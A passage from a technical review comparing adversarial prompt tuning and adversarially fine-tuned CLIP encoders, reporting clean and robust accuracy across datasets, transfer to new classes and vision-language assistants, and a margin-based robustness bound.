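The linear head discards the text encoder, so it has to learn every class from images alone, while a prompt still contains the class name. A head that started from the hand-written class embeddings would be a stronger baseline. The linear head also underfit ImageNet, even with 100 images per class, and raising the number of epochs from 20 to 50 didn't help. Its averages may therefore understate what a well-trained head can do.

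A prompt with one vector of 512 numbers per class has roughly as many parameters as the linear head. With 16 shots, this prompt has higher clean accuracy than the head (53.8% versus 51.5%) but slightly lower robust accuracy (20.8% versus 22.9%).

The results at 1/255 are similar. Hand-written prompts score 45.2% clean and 32.1% robust on the encoder used for this budget. With one shot, the shared prompt raises these figures to 51.3% and 35.1%, while class-specific prompts lower them to 39.9% and 26.2%. With all the data, class-specific prompts reach 73.5% and 57.1%, and the linear head reaches 71.1% and 56.9%.

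Li and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 encoder with 16 shots at 1/255. Class-specific prompts and the linear head were almost equally robust, at 39.3% and 39.1%, but clean accuracy was 10 points higher with the prompts.

Adding a pixel pattern to a trained prompt makes little difference. With all the training data and a perturbation size of 4/255, it raises the shared prompt's robust accuracy from 24.8% to 25.3% and lowers its clean accuracy from 54.9% to 54.2%. Li and colleagues call the two methods complementary, but a half-point gain in robust accuracy is weak evidence for that.

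Under AutoAttack, the gain from class-specific prompts trained on all the data shrinks from 16.7 points to 13.9. Li and colleagues ran this check on only 5,000 ImageNet test images to save computation. They did not run AutoAttack on the linear head or the pixel pattern, so the near tie between the head and the class-specific prompts was measured only under PGD.

### How much of the gain is ordinary adaptation?

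A prompt can raise robust accuracy simply by helping CLIP classify more images correctly before any attack. Hand-written prompts can do some of this too, since people tailored their wording to each dataset, using "a centered satellite photo of a" for satellite images, for example. But choosing a phrase leaves much less room to fit a dataset than training the prompt vectors does.

Comparing prompts trained on clean images with prompts trained on attacked images helps to separate adaptation from robustness. Li and colleagues trained one shared prompt of each kind, both with 16 shots on the same encoder, and tested them at 4/255. They publish the differences for each dataset. On average, training on attacked images raises robust accuracy by 6.9 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.8 points. Subtracting these differences from APT's results gives the middle row below. The last column is robust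 accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Prompt | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Share surviving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 33.0 | 10.3 | 31 |
| Shared, trained on clean images | 54.9 | 13.3 | 24 |
| Shared, trained on attacked images (APT) | 51.1 | 20.2 | 40 |

Tuning the prompt on clean images gives the same gain in clean accuracy as APT, but only 3 of the 10 points that APT adds in robust accuracy. The other 7 points come from training on attacked images, so APT does more than adapt to the dataset.

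The tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy varies by dataset. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, training on attacked images raises robust accuracy by 16.8 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.4. On StanfordCars, it raises robust accuracy by 4.9 points and lowers clean accuracy by 7.9. The gain in robust accuracy is larger than the loss in clean accuracy on 8 of the 11 datasets.

At 1/255, more of the gain probably comes from adaptation. With hand-written prompts, 71% of correctly classified images survive the attack. If that share had stayed the same, the rise in clean accuracy to 73.5% would have lifted robust accuracy from 32.1% to 52.2%. That is 20 of the 25 points that class-specific prompts gain with all the data. This estimate is rough because the share can fall when a prompt is trained only on clean images, as the results at 4/255 show.

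In their 2026 rerun of APT, Chen and colleagues report exact results for each dataset. They train on 16 images per class from half of each dataset's classes, at 4/255, and test on new images of those classes. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Hand-written prompt | APT |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 48.2 / 23.5 | 81.8 / 54.8 |
| Flowers102 | 40.7 / 14.8 | 84.9 / 49.6 |
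| Caltech101 | 85.4 / 49.5 | 90.8 / 65.1 |
| OxfordPets | 74.1 / 20.2 | 74.2 / 27.4 |
| ImageNet | 43.7 / 11.4 | 44.5 / 13.8 |

The largest gains are on flowers and satellite images, where the encoder does poorly with hand-written prompts. On OxfordPets, the learned prompt adds 7 points of robustness but barely changes clean accuracy, so this gain can't come from classifying more clean images correctly.

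ImageNet is a special case because the TeCoA encoder has already trained on all of its labels, using a hand-written template. The prompt has little left to learn, so it adds only 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 2.4 points of robust accuracy. In the original experiment, Li and colleagues found similar gains of 1.1 and 1.9 points with 16 shots.

### What the encoder contributes

When Li and colleagues tried APT on a standard encoder, it did not improve on hand-written prompts, so the 16.7 points it adds to a robust encoder depend on the earlier fine-tuning.

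FAP, which trains prompts in both encoders, does work on a standard encoder and is a better test case. The FAP paper and Chen and colleagues both ran it on the same 11 datasets, with 16 shots and half of each dataset's classes. Both used a ViT-B/32 and 100-step PGD at 1/255, but the FAP paper started from the standard encoder, while Chen and colleagues started from a TeCoA encoder.

| Starting encoder | Hand-written prompt | FAP |
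|---|---|---|
| Standard | not available | 70.5 / 38.1 |
| TeCoA | 54.4 / 40.1 | 72.4 / 57.3 |

FAP's robust accuracy is 19 points higher on a TeCoA encoder than on a standard one, with no apparent loss of clean accuracy. The two results come from different teams, so differences in training may explain a few of those points, but probably not all 19. On the TeCoA encoder, FAP's robust accuracy is 17 points higher than the hand-written prompt's. FAP on a standard encoder is about as robust as the TeCoA encoder with no trained prompt, but its clean accuracy is 16 points higher.

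#### Clean accuracy lost before prompt tuning

The fine-tuned encoder had already lost clean accuracy before anyone trained a prompt for it. Li and colleagues don't report standard CLIP's clean accuracy on their 11 datasets, so the size of the loss is uncertain. As a rough guide, the standard ViT-B/32 averages 60.0% on the 16 datasets in the PMG-AFT paper and 64.1% on the 13 datasets outside ImageNet in the FARE paper.

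If Li and colleagues' datasets are about as difficult, fine-tuning at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by 27 to 31 points. Class-specific prompts trained on all the data add 26.4 points, which brings clean accuracy almost back to standard CLIP's level. With 16 shots, the shared prompt adds 18 points. At 1/255, class-specific prompts trained on all the data reach 73.5%, well above standard CLIP.

This doesn't mean that the prompt restores the accuracy the encoder lost in adversarial fine-tuning, because standard CLIP reaches about 60% without labeled images from these datasets and would probably score higher with a trained prompt of its own. On ImageNet, where the TeCoA encoder was already trained on the labels, it scores 39.9% at 4/255 with hand-written prompts, compared with about 62% for the standard encoder. The trained prompt recovers only about 1 point of that 22-point gap.

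#### The missing control

A fair control would start from the same TeCoA encoder and continue fine-tuning its weights on the same labeled images, with the TeCoA loss, hand-written prompts, and a carefully chosen learning rate. With one image per class, updating all 88 million weights could overfit badly, so the control should include a version that updates only a small part of the encoder.

Li and colleagues did not run this control, and every method they compare keeps the encoder frozen. They argue that full fine-tuning takes too many resources as models grow, and that it may distort the features learned in pre-training. Chen and colleagues include a TeCoA encoder to represent fine-tuning, but they test it with hand-written prompts and never train it on the target dataset.

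The comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 described earlier trained weights and visual prompts on the same images, but they started from the standard encoder and used far more than 16 images per class. Which approach did better on CIFAR-100 also depended on the loss. These comparisons don't show which approach would work better with only a few images and an encoder that is already robust.

### Prompts made of real words

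Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-free and Accessible Prompt Learning to Enhance Adversarial Robustness*, restrict the prompt to words and word fragments from CLIP's own vocabulary. A user can then paste the result after "a photo of a dog" without access to the model's internal vectors. Their method, PFPT, searches for the words in two stages:

1. For each position in the prompt, use the gradient to rank the vocabulary by how much each entry should raise the probability of the correct class on attacked images. Keep the top candidates.
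2. Combine candidates of equal rank across positions, so that all the first choices form one prompt, all the second choices another, and so on. Choose the combination that classifies attacked images well and changes the original prompt's predictions on clean images least.

They also use a TeCoA encoder with a ViT-B/32 and the same 11 datasets. The rows labeled "APT" in their results are for APT's vectors after rounding to the nearest vocabulary entries, so the table adds the unrounded results from Li and colleagues, for shared vectors at 4/255. The two papers' hand-written baselines agree to within 0.3 points.

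| Prompt | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 32.8 / 10.1 | 32.8 / 10.1 | 32.8 / 10.1 |
| APT, rounded to words | 33.7 / 10.7 | 34.7 / 10.7 | 34.3 / 11.2 |
| PFPT | 36.4 / 12.6 | 37.8 / 13.3 | 37.6 / 13.8 |
| APT, original vectors | 33.1 / 11.4 | 41.8 / 15.2 | 51.1 / 20.2 |

With one image per class, PFPT's real words do slightly better than APT's unrestricted vectors, perhaps because the small set of choices limits overfitting. APT improves quickly with more data, while PFPT barely improves and reaches only 14.2% robust accuracy with 100 images per class. Rounding APT's vectors to the nearest words removes most of its gain, so the gain depends on the vectors' exact values.

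PFPT gains surprisingly much on ImageNet. With 16 shots at 4/255, it scores 44.9% clean and 14.8% robust, 5.2 and 4.6 points above the hand-written prompt. APT gains only 1 to 2 points there, although its vectors can take any value, including those of real words. The two prompts differ in length and position, but this seems unlikely to explain the gap. Either better training would help APT on ImageNet, or something in the PFPT test inflates its score. If PFPT's result holds up, APT's small gain is weaker evidence of how much a prompt can add on ImageNet.

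### Newer methods and other robust encoders

ADAPT, a 2026 method from Chen and colleagues, trains a target prompt alongside "decoy" prompts that are discarded after training. The decoys learn to classify attacked images while their class embeddings move away from those of the hand-written prompts. Training keeps the target prompt's class embeddings close to the hand-written ones and, on average over the classes, perpendicular to the decoy embeddings. This is meant to keep the target prompt from relying on shortcuts that work only for the training classes.

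ADAPT mainly targets new classes and adds little on the training classes. The table shows results on the training classes with a TeCoA ViT-B/32, 16 shots and a budget of 4/255, averaged over 11 datasets. ADAPT-M is a version of ADAPT that, like FAP, has prompts in both encoders.

| Method | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 44.5 | 14.6 |
| APT | 58.6 | 27.4 |
| ADAPT | 60.0 | 27.5 |
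| FAP | 58.0 | 28.0 |
| ADAPT-M | 56.8 | 28.5 |

All four trained methods are within 1.1 points of each other in robust accuracy. The clean average for hand-written prompts is probably too high, because it includes 59.5% on Food101. The encoder for the easier 1/255 budget scores only 55.2% on the same classes, which suggests that the 59.5% is a misprint.

Newer methods help more when labeled images are scarce. Chen and colleagues also train on all the classes of each dataset and score the results by the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, $2CR/(C+R)$, which is low if either is low. With one shot, this score is 16.3 for hand-written prompts, 17.4 for APT and 20.0 for ADAPT-M. With 16 shots, APT reaches 29.0 and ADAPT-M 30.1, so ADAPT-M's lead over APT shrinks from 2.6 points to 1.1.

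Jia and colleagues report that ER-APT, which trains prompts against a more varied set of attacks, is more robust than earlier prompt methods, including FAP. CAPT also starts from a TeCoA encoder. Its 2-point gain mentioned earlier comes from one ablation on StanfordCars alone, which isn't enough to show an average gain over APT.

Changing the encoder makes a larger difference than changing the prompt method. Chen and colleagues tested prompts on a FARE encoder and on a larger TeCoA encoder, again on the training classes with a budget of 4/255. The averages below cover ten datasets and exclude ImageNet.

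| Robust encoder | Hand-written | APT | ADAPT | FAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, ViT-B/32 | 44.6 / 14.9 | 60.0 / 28.8 | 61.3 / 28.9 | 59.5 / 29.4 |
| FARE, ViT-B/32 | 50.7 / 18.8 | 69.3 / 35.5 | 70.3 / 35.2 | 64.8 / 37.1 |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 49.3 / 35.5 | 76.0 / 59.9 | 76.3 / 61.2 | 72.2 / 58.7 |

The first row gives corrected averages because the published ones divide totals for ten datasets by 11. If the other two rows contain the same mistake, their figures should be a tenth higher, which would widen the gaps between encoders.

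With APT, replacing the TeCoA encoder with FARE adds at least 6.7 points of robustness and 9 points of clean accuracy. The three prompt methods differ by less than 2 points of robustness on the FARE encoder. APT also adds more to FARE than to the TeCoA encoder of the same size, so a better starting encoder doesn't reduce the gain from the prompt. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of FARE's loss, since the two encoders may also differ in training settings.

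Chen and colleagues report that APT achieves similar accuracy on OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, with 69.8% clean and 35.4% robust. It is unclear whether they started from an adversarially fine-tuned version, but that seems more likely because the figures are so close to those for FARE. If they started from a standard encoder, the result would contradict Li and colleagues' finding that APT fails on such encoders.

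These experiments did not include PMG-AFT or the newer QT-AFT, AGFT and TRAG encoders. TRAG's robust accuracy was 5.8 points higher than FARE's in the 2026 rerun at 2/255, but it is unknown whether that lead would remain with a trained prompt.

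## Which robustness carries over to new classes, datasets and tasks?

An adversarially fine-tuned image encoder stays partly robust on new images, classes and even tasks, although fine-tuning adds very little robustness on some datasets. Adding trained prompts to such an encoder improves robustness by only a point or two outside the prompts' training data, and text prompts often make the encoder less robust on new classes.

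### The same classes in different images

Li and colleagues trained each of their defenses on 16 ImageNet photographs per class, using a TeCoA encoder at 4/255. They tested the defenses on four datasets that share classes with ImageNet but contain different images. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet's, ImageNet-Sketch has drawings, and ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons and other renditions. ObjectNet has household objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual places. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

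| Test images | Hand-written | Pixel pattern | Linear head | APT, class-specific | APT, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39.9 / 10.3 | 39.6 / 11.2 | 31.9 / 12.9 | 37.2 / 9.5 | 40.8 / 12.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 32.7 / 7.5 | 32.7 / 8.1 | 25.6 / 9.5 | 28.9 / 6.7 | 33.2 / 9.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 17.4 / 7.2 | 17.4 / 7.7 | 10.0 / 5.1 | 12.7 / 4.8 | 18.4 / 8.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 21.5 / 5.8 | 21.5 / 6.3 | 13.3 / 4.6 | 15.1 / 3.6 | 22.7 / 7.0 |
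| ObjectNet | 9.2 / 1.2 | 9.1 / 1.3 | 5.6 / 0.9 | 7.2 / 0.6 | 9.3 / 1.5 |

The linear head is the most robust option on ImageNet and on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2, but on drawings it falls to 5.1%, below even the hand-written prompt. This is probably because the head learned each class only from photographs. A prompt contains the class name, and CLIP's original training connected names with both drawings and photographs.

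Class-specific prompts also include the class name, yet they are less robust than hand-written prompts on all five datasets, so including the name is not enough. In these prompts, each class has its own four trained vectors, or 2,048 numbers fitted to 16 photographs, and these vectors can apparently outweigh the name's effect.

The shared prompt's advantage over the hand-written prompt carries over. Its robust accuracy is about a fifth higher in relative terms on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, and about a tenth higher on drawings, but the gain is at most 2 percentage points on any dataset. Changing the images affects robust accuracy much more than changing the prompt does. With the shared prompt, robust accuracy falls from 12.3% on ImageNet to 1.5% on ObjectNet.

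Newer methods do not change this result much. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, replacing ObjectNet with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier classifier got them wrong. Average robust accuracy on the four target datasets was 6.9% for hand-written prompts and between 7.6% and 7.8% for APT, FAP, ADAPT and ADAPT-M.

The two papers' results for hand-written prompts agree to within 0.4 points on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-R, Chen and colleagues report 37.5% clean and 12.5% robust accuracy, about twice the figures in the table. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so one paper may have used only those 200 class names as possible labels and the other all 1,000.

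### New classes, with a prompt trained on ImageNet

A shared prompt can go before any class name. Class-specific prompts and linear heads have no trained parameters for a new class, so Li and colleagues leave them out of their tests on new classes.

The shared prompt in these tests was a single vector, trained on 100 ImageNet images per class and applied to ten other datasets. The encoder and budget were the same as before.

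| Prompt | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One general template for all datasets | 31.4 | 10.4 |
| Template written for each dataset | 32.3 | 10.3 |
| Pixel pattern | 31.4 | 11.2 |
| APT, one shared vector | 32.5 | 12.1 |

When APT is trained on data other than the test datasets, its robust accuracy is 1.7 points higher than the general template's. When it is trained on the test datasets, with 16 images per class, the gain is about 10 points. Its clean accuracy is nearly the same as that of templates handwritten for each dataset. On EuroSAT's satellite images, however, the handwritten template "a centered satellite photo of" reaches 20.3% clean accuracy, compared with 16.9% for APT.

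OxfordPets accounts for over 40% of APT's gain in robustness. APT raises robust accuracy on OxfordPets from 14.6% to 21.9%, and without this dataset the average gain falls to 1.1 points. ImageNet includes more than 100 dog breeds, so many of the OxfordPets classes are not really new.

Even the small gain in clean accuracy depends on how the prompt was trained. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 16 vectors and 16 images per class, APT lowered average clean accuracy on the ten datasets from 33.0% to 31.5% and raised robust accuracy from 10.9% to 11.7%. FAP, ADAPT and ADAPT-M reached robust accuracies between 11.7% and 12.1%, and also lost some clean accuracy.

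#### FAP's transfer from a standard encoder

FAP can improve robustness much more, because it starts from an encoder with almost none. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 16 ImageNet images per class at 1/255 and tested it on the ten other datasets with 100-step PGD. It averaged 48.2% clean and 25.1% robust accuracy, compared with about 62% and 4% for the standard encoder without FAP.

This matches the large visual prompt trained on all of ImageNet. A smaller visual prompt trained on the same 16 images per class reached only 42.0% and 13.0%. Doubling FAP's training images and extending its prompts from 9 to 12 layers added less than 2 points of clean accuracy and 0.3 of robust accuracy. Using a ViT-B/16 didn't help either.

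Like the large visual prompt, FAP is still about 7 points less robust than the fine-tuned TeCoA encoder in Li and colleagues' tests.

The average also hides large differences between datasets in how much clean accuracy is lost. Clean accuracy drops only from 91.5% to 87.8% on Caltech101, but from 80.5% to 55.8% on Food101. On EuroSAT it drops from 45.2% to 15.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among its ten classes.

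AutoAttack's two PGD variants lower FAP's average robust accuracy on the ten datasets from about 25% to 18%. The choice of prompt method matters little under this attack. With ImageNet included, FAP and AdvMaPLe both average 17.4%, and AdvVLP averages 17.0%. On EuroSAT, FAP classifies only 1.2% of attacked images correctly.

### New classes, with a prompt trained on a few others

Base-to-new tests are a harder kind of transfer for APT, although they should be easier because the new classes come from the same dataset as the training classes and the images have much the same style.

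Chen and colleagues ran this test on 11 datasets with TeCoA encoders and 16 images per training class. On the training classes, all the trained prompts were far more robust than hand-written ones. The table shows the results on the new classes, again with clean accuracy first.

| Prompt | New classes, 4/255 | New classes, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 42.2 / 16.1 | 55.6 / 41.6 |
| APT | 30.1 / 11.0 | 44.0 / 31.7 |
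| ADAPT | 39.0 / 15.7 | 51.0 / 38.0 |
| FAP | 39.8 / 16.2 | 56.6 / 43.3 |
| ADAPT-M | 41.4 / 17.8 | 61.2 / 45.9 |

APT makes the encoder less robust on new classes than it was before prompt training, on 9 of the 11 datasets at 4/255. In the most extreme case, EuroSAT, APT more than doubles robust accuracy on the five training classes but lowers it from 22.4% to 5.3% on the five new ones. Clean accuracy on the new classes is 12.0%, below the 20% expected from random guessing.

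The number of training classes probably explains much of the difference from the ImageNet results. A vector shared by five kinds of land cover can fit their peculiarities more closely than one that has to suit 1,000 classes. When Chen and colleagues split ImageNet itself and trained on 500 of its classes, APT's robust accuracy on the new classes was only 1.2 points below the hand-written prompt's.

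#### Is it robustness that overfits?

Chen and colleagues call the problem "robust generalization overfitting". During training on Caltech101, the loss under attack stayed stable on test images of the training classes but rose on the new classes, where the gap between the loss on attacked and clean images also widened. They saw the same pattern with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and with 50 to 200 epochs, so it doesn't come from one bad setting.

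On the new classes at 4/255, APT's clean accuracy is 29% lower than the hand-written prompt's in relative terms, and its robust accuracy is 32% lower. Of the images that each prompt classifies correctly without an attack, 38% are still classified correctly under attack with the hand-written prompt and 36% with APT. Most of the lost robustness therefore seems to come from APT getting more images wrong before any attack, which is ordinary overfitting to the training classes.

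They attribute the failure to shortcuts learned in training, features that separate the training classes but mean nothing for others. Their example has two classes, centered at $(1.5, 3)$ and $(-1.5, -3)$ in training, where the first coordinate is a meaningful feature and the second is a shortcut. A classifier with weights 1.5 and 3 gives the center of the first class a score of $1.5 \times 1.5 + 3 \times 3 = 11.25$, and a positive score means the first class. In the new data the shortcut changes sign, so the first class is centered at $(1.5, -3)$ and scores $2.25 - 9 = -6.75$. The classifier gets it wrong even though the meaningful feature hasn't changed. The example shows how a shortcut could cause the failure, but it was built to contain one, so it doesn't show that shortcuts are the cause in practice.

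#### What ADAPT can recover

ADAPT keeps the trained class embeddings close to the hand-written ones and away from its decoy prompts, which recovers most of what APT loses. Chen and colleagues support this design with a theorem.

Suppose every image embedding, attacked or not, is the sum of two perpendicular parts, $z = s + u$. The part $s$ contains what is meaningful for new classes, and $u$ contains the shortcuts and has length at most $B$. Suppose also that hand-written class embeddings contain no shortcut part. Take an image of class $y$ for which the hand-written prompt scores the correct class at least $\gamma$ higher than any other. If each trained class embedding $t_k$ is within $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$ of the hand-written one and has a shortcut part no longer than $\varepsilon_U$, then for every wrong class $c$

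$$\langle z, t_y - t_c \rangle \;\ge\; \gamma - 2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}} - 2B\varepsilon_U.$$

The proof adds up the possible losses:

1. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, $s$ has length at most 1. Moving one class embedding by $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$ therefore changes its score against $s$ by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$. Two class embeddings move, so the lead shrinks by at most $2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$.
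2. The shortcut part of the image interacts only with the shortcut parts of the two class embeddings, which costs at most $B\varepsilon_U$ for each.

If the right-hand side is positive, the trained prompt also classifies the image correctly, whatever the shortcut part looks like.

The guarantee covers only images that the hand-written prompt already classifies correctly with some margin, so it doesn't imply that a trained prompt will beat the hand-written one on new classes. In the experiments, ADAPT's text prompt doesn't beat the hand-written prompt at either budget. FAP and ADAPT-M do beat it in robust accuracy, and both also train tokens in the image encoder.

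ADAPT's decoys influence the final prompt only through the term that keeps the prompt away from them. Without that term, new-class accuracy at 4/255 is 37.5% clean and 13.2% robust, compared with 30.1% and 11.0% for APT and 39.0% and 15.7% for the full method. Staying close to the hand-written prompt therefore accounts for most of ADAPT's gain over APT in clean accuracy, while the decoys account for about half of the gain in robustness.

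Stronger attacks reduce the advantage of the newer methods. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, new-class robust accuracy is 14.5% for hand-written prompts, 9.4% for APT, 13.8% for ADAPT, 13.4% for FAP and 15.2% for ADAPT-M. These figures exclude ImageNet and correct the published averages as before. Only ADAPT-M still beats the hand-written prompt, by less than a percentage point. Chen and colleagues also designed an attack that uses the decoys to choose which wrong classes to target. It lowered ADAPT's new-class robustness across all 11 datasets from 15.7% to 13.7%.

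APT overfits on other robust encoders too. It lowers new-class robust accuracy from 21.0% to 13.5% on a FARE encoder at 4/255, and from 40.0% to 32.5% on a larger TeCoA encoder (ViT-L/14). ADAPT-M raises it to 25.7% on the FARE encoder and 40.8% on the TeCoA encoder. ADAPT-M's result on FARE is the clearest case of a trained prompt making a robust encoder more robust on classes not used to train the prompt, but even there it lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points.

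Zhou and colleagues' base-to-new test of FAP on a standard encoder shows a similar limit. FAP clearly beats AdvVLP in robust accuracy on the training classes, but on new classes it leads by only 0.3 points (21.9% versus 21.6%), far less than the variation between runs. FAP's more elaborate loss seems to help mostly on the training classes.

### How the fine-tuning dataset affects transfer

The robustness gained from adversarial fine-tuning also depends on the training data. In Wang and colleagues' tests, encoders fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet were on average about 6 points more robust than those fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with either the PMG-AFT or the TeCoA loss. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes and more detailed images, and either difference could explain the gain.

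Fine-tuning on full ImageNet appears to work better still. In the October 2026 rerun, the PMG-AFT encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet was nearly 11 points more robust at 1/255 than the Tiny-ImageNet version in the original paper. The two averages cover different sets of datasets, and the rerun's set includes ImageNet and two of its variants. But the rerun also used a stronger attack, which would tend to lower its score, so such a large gap is hard to dismiss.

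The rerun showed no sign that captioned web images transfer better than ImageNet, even though they cover more subjects and CLIP itself learned from such data. But the test datasets favored ImageNet, so web images may still help on subjects that ImageNet lacks.

#### Datasets that stay weak

An average over many datasets can make an encoder look more generally robust than it is. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports results on each dataset separately for ViT-B/16 encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested with AutoAttack at 4/255.

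| Dataset | TeCoA | PMG-AFT |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (ten common objects and animals) | 91.7 / 68.6 | 92.5 / 70.3 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 74.7 / 49.0 | 77.7 / 55.8 |
| OxfordPets | 71.8 / 39.2 | 67.1 / 39.6 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 34.7 / 10.5 | 34.9 / 10.1 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 17.0 / 9.8 | 23.5 / 3.1 |
| Food101 | 20.9 / 6.0 | 27.9 / 5.6 |
| Flowers102 | 19.5 / 5.8 | 9.9 / 3.0 |
| StanfordCars | 12.6 / 2.6 | 8.6 / 1.1 |
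| FGVCAircraft | 6.9 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 0.3 |

Robustness transfers best to images that resemble ImageNet. STL-10's images come from the larger ImageNet collection, and OxfordPets overlaps with ImageNet's dog breeds. Robustness transfers worst to datasets that require telling similar things apart, such as models of car or aircraft. ImageNet has broad classes such as "sports car" and "airliner", so training on its labels doesn't require the encoder to keep the details that distinguish one car or aircraft model from another.

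Robust accuracy is low for different reasons on different datasets. Even the standard ViT-B/32 classifies only 19% of clean aircraft images correctly, so there was little accuracy to preserve. It classifies 80% of clean food images correctly, but the TeCoA and PMG-AFT encoders have lost most of that accuracy. FARE, which doesn't train on labels, retains much more clean accuracy than they do on the same ViT-B/16, with 44.3% on Food101 and 39.5% on StanfordCars.

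The choice of training text can also improve robustness on particular datasets. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* found that removing nouns from its training captions could improve robustness in texture classification, where the class names are adjectives such as "striped".

A prompt trained on ImageNet barely raises robust accuracy on the datasets where it is lowest. In Li and colleagues' test on new classes, APT's robust accuracy was 0.8% on aircraft, 1.5% on cars and 3.8% on food, in each case less than one percentage point above the general template. Training the prompt on labeled images from the dataset itself can help, as APT's large gain on flowers shows, but then the test no longer measures transfer.

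### New tasks: captions and questions

CLIP's image encoder is also a component of vision-language assistants, which describe pictures and answer questions about them. LLaVA, one widely used example, works in three steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, one for each patch.
2. A small connector network converts these into vectors of the kind its language model takes as input.
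3. The language model reads them together with the user's question and writes an answer.

The connector and the language model were trained on the standard encoder's vectors, so a replacement encoder has to produce similar vectors to work with them. FARE's loss trains for this similarity directly.

Schlarmann and colleagues put a FARE encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the system. The encoder had been fine-tuned without captions, questions or answers. Under attack at 2/255, LLaVA's average score on captioning and question-answering tasks was 33.2 with the FARE encoder and 2.3 with the standard one. The score combines different measures for the two kinds of task, so it isn't a percentage of correct answers, but 2.3 is close to total failure.

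A learned CLIP text prompt can't make LLaVA more robust, because its vectors go into CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA doesn't use. LLaVA's language model has its own word vectors, so the prompt would be meaningless if copied there. Any robustness APT adds is in the class embeddings, so it doesn't carry over to tasks that have no classes to compare.

A visual prompt could in principle be moved to an assistant along with the encoder. A user would add the pixel pattern to each picture or keep the trained tokens inside the encoder, and either would change the patch vectors. FAP and ADAPT both train visual tokens, but their papers report tests only on classification, so it is unknown whether the robustness would carry over to an assistant.

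An encoder with FAP's prompts may not work as well in LLaVA as one trained with FARE, because FAP's loss favors prompts that push the embeddings of clean and attacked images apart, and LLaVA's connector receives image vectors directly, without any class texts to cancel out the difference. The drop in clean accuracy on datasets such as EuroSAT also suggests that FAP's tokens change how the encoder represents clean images, not only attacked ones.

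Most of the prompt experiments use a ViT-B/32, whose tokens have 768 dimensions, while LLaVA uses a ViT-L/14, whose tokens have 1,024, so the published designs would need new training before anyone could try them in LLaVA. ADAPT-M's results on a ViT-L/14 show that such training is feasible. But ADAPT-M's encoder was already robust, so a test in LLaVA would also have to separate the effect of the prompt tokens from that of the encoder.

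## Do prompts move the decision boundary or change how images are represented?

Text prompts only move the boundary between classes. The image encoder never receives the text prompt, so every image keeps the same embedding. Visual prompts change the embeddings, and in at least one test this made CLIP much more robust. It is less clear how they do this, because papers on prompt defenses mostly report accuracy and rarely measure the embeddings.

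### What an attacker can reach

Write $r(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$, scaled to length 1. An attacker can submit any image within the perturbation budget, so the embeddings available to them are

$$R(x) = \{\, r(z) : \|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The set of embeddings an attacker can reach depends on the image, the perturbation budget and the image encoder. Training the text prompt leaves this set unchanged and can only change which class CLIP assigns to each embedding.

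A prediction is robust if every embedding in $R(x)$ is closest to the correct class vector. Nobody can check them all, but two numbers are enough for a guarantee. Let $s_k$ be the text embedding of class $k$, also scaled to length 1, $y$ the correct class and $c$ a rival. The two numbers are the margin on the clean image and the largest shift that an attack can cause:

$$m_c(x) = \langle r(x),\, s_y - s_c\rangle, \qquad \rho(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|r(z) - r(x)\|.$$

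No attack within the budget can change a correct prediction if

$$m_c(x) > \rho(x)\,\|s_y - s_c\| \quad \text{for every rival } c.$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. On an attacked image $z$, the margin is $m_c(x) + \langle r(z) - r(x),\, s_y - s_c\rangle$.
2. An inner product is never lower than minus the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The attack can therefore lower the margin by at most $\rho(x)\,\|s_y - s_c\|$.
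3. If the clean margin is larger than that, it stays positive against every rival, and the correct class wins.

After dividing both sides of the condition by $\|s_y - s_c\|$, the left side is the distance from the embedding to the boundary between the two classes, and the right side is how far an attack can move the embedding. A text prompt can change only the distance to the boundary. Fine-tuning the image encoder can change that distance and also reduce how far an attack can move the embedding.

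The guarantee is very conservative. Suppose an image's similarity to the correct class is 0.05 higher than to a rival class, and the two class vectors have a cosine of 0.8. The vectors are $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.63$ apart, so the condition holds only if no attack moves the embedding by more than about 0.08, an angle of 4.5°. An attack could move the embedding much further and still fail if the movement is mostly parallel to the boundary.

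### An example in two dimensions

In a simplified example, embeddings are directions on a circle. Two cat images lie at 10° and 20°, and two dog images at 60° and 70°. The class vector for "cat" is at 0° and the one for "dog" is at 60°, so the decision boundary is halfway between them, at 30°. Without an attack, CLIP classifies all four images correctly.

Suppose an attack can move any embedding by up to 15°. It can move the cat at 20° to 35°, which is on the dog side of the boundary. If a text prompt moves the dog vector to 80°, the boundary is at 40°, and the attack can't push any of the four images across it.

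| Image | Reachable with a 15° shift | Boundary at 30° | Boundary at 40° | Reachable with a 60° shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat at 10° | −5° to 25° | Safe | Safe | −50° to 70° |
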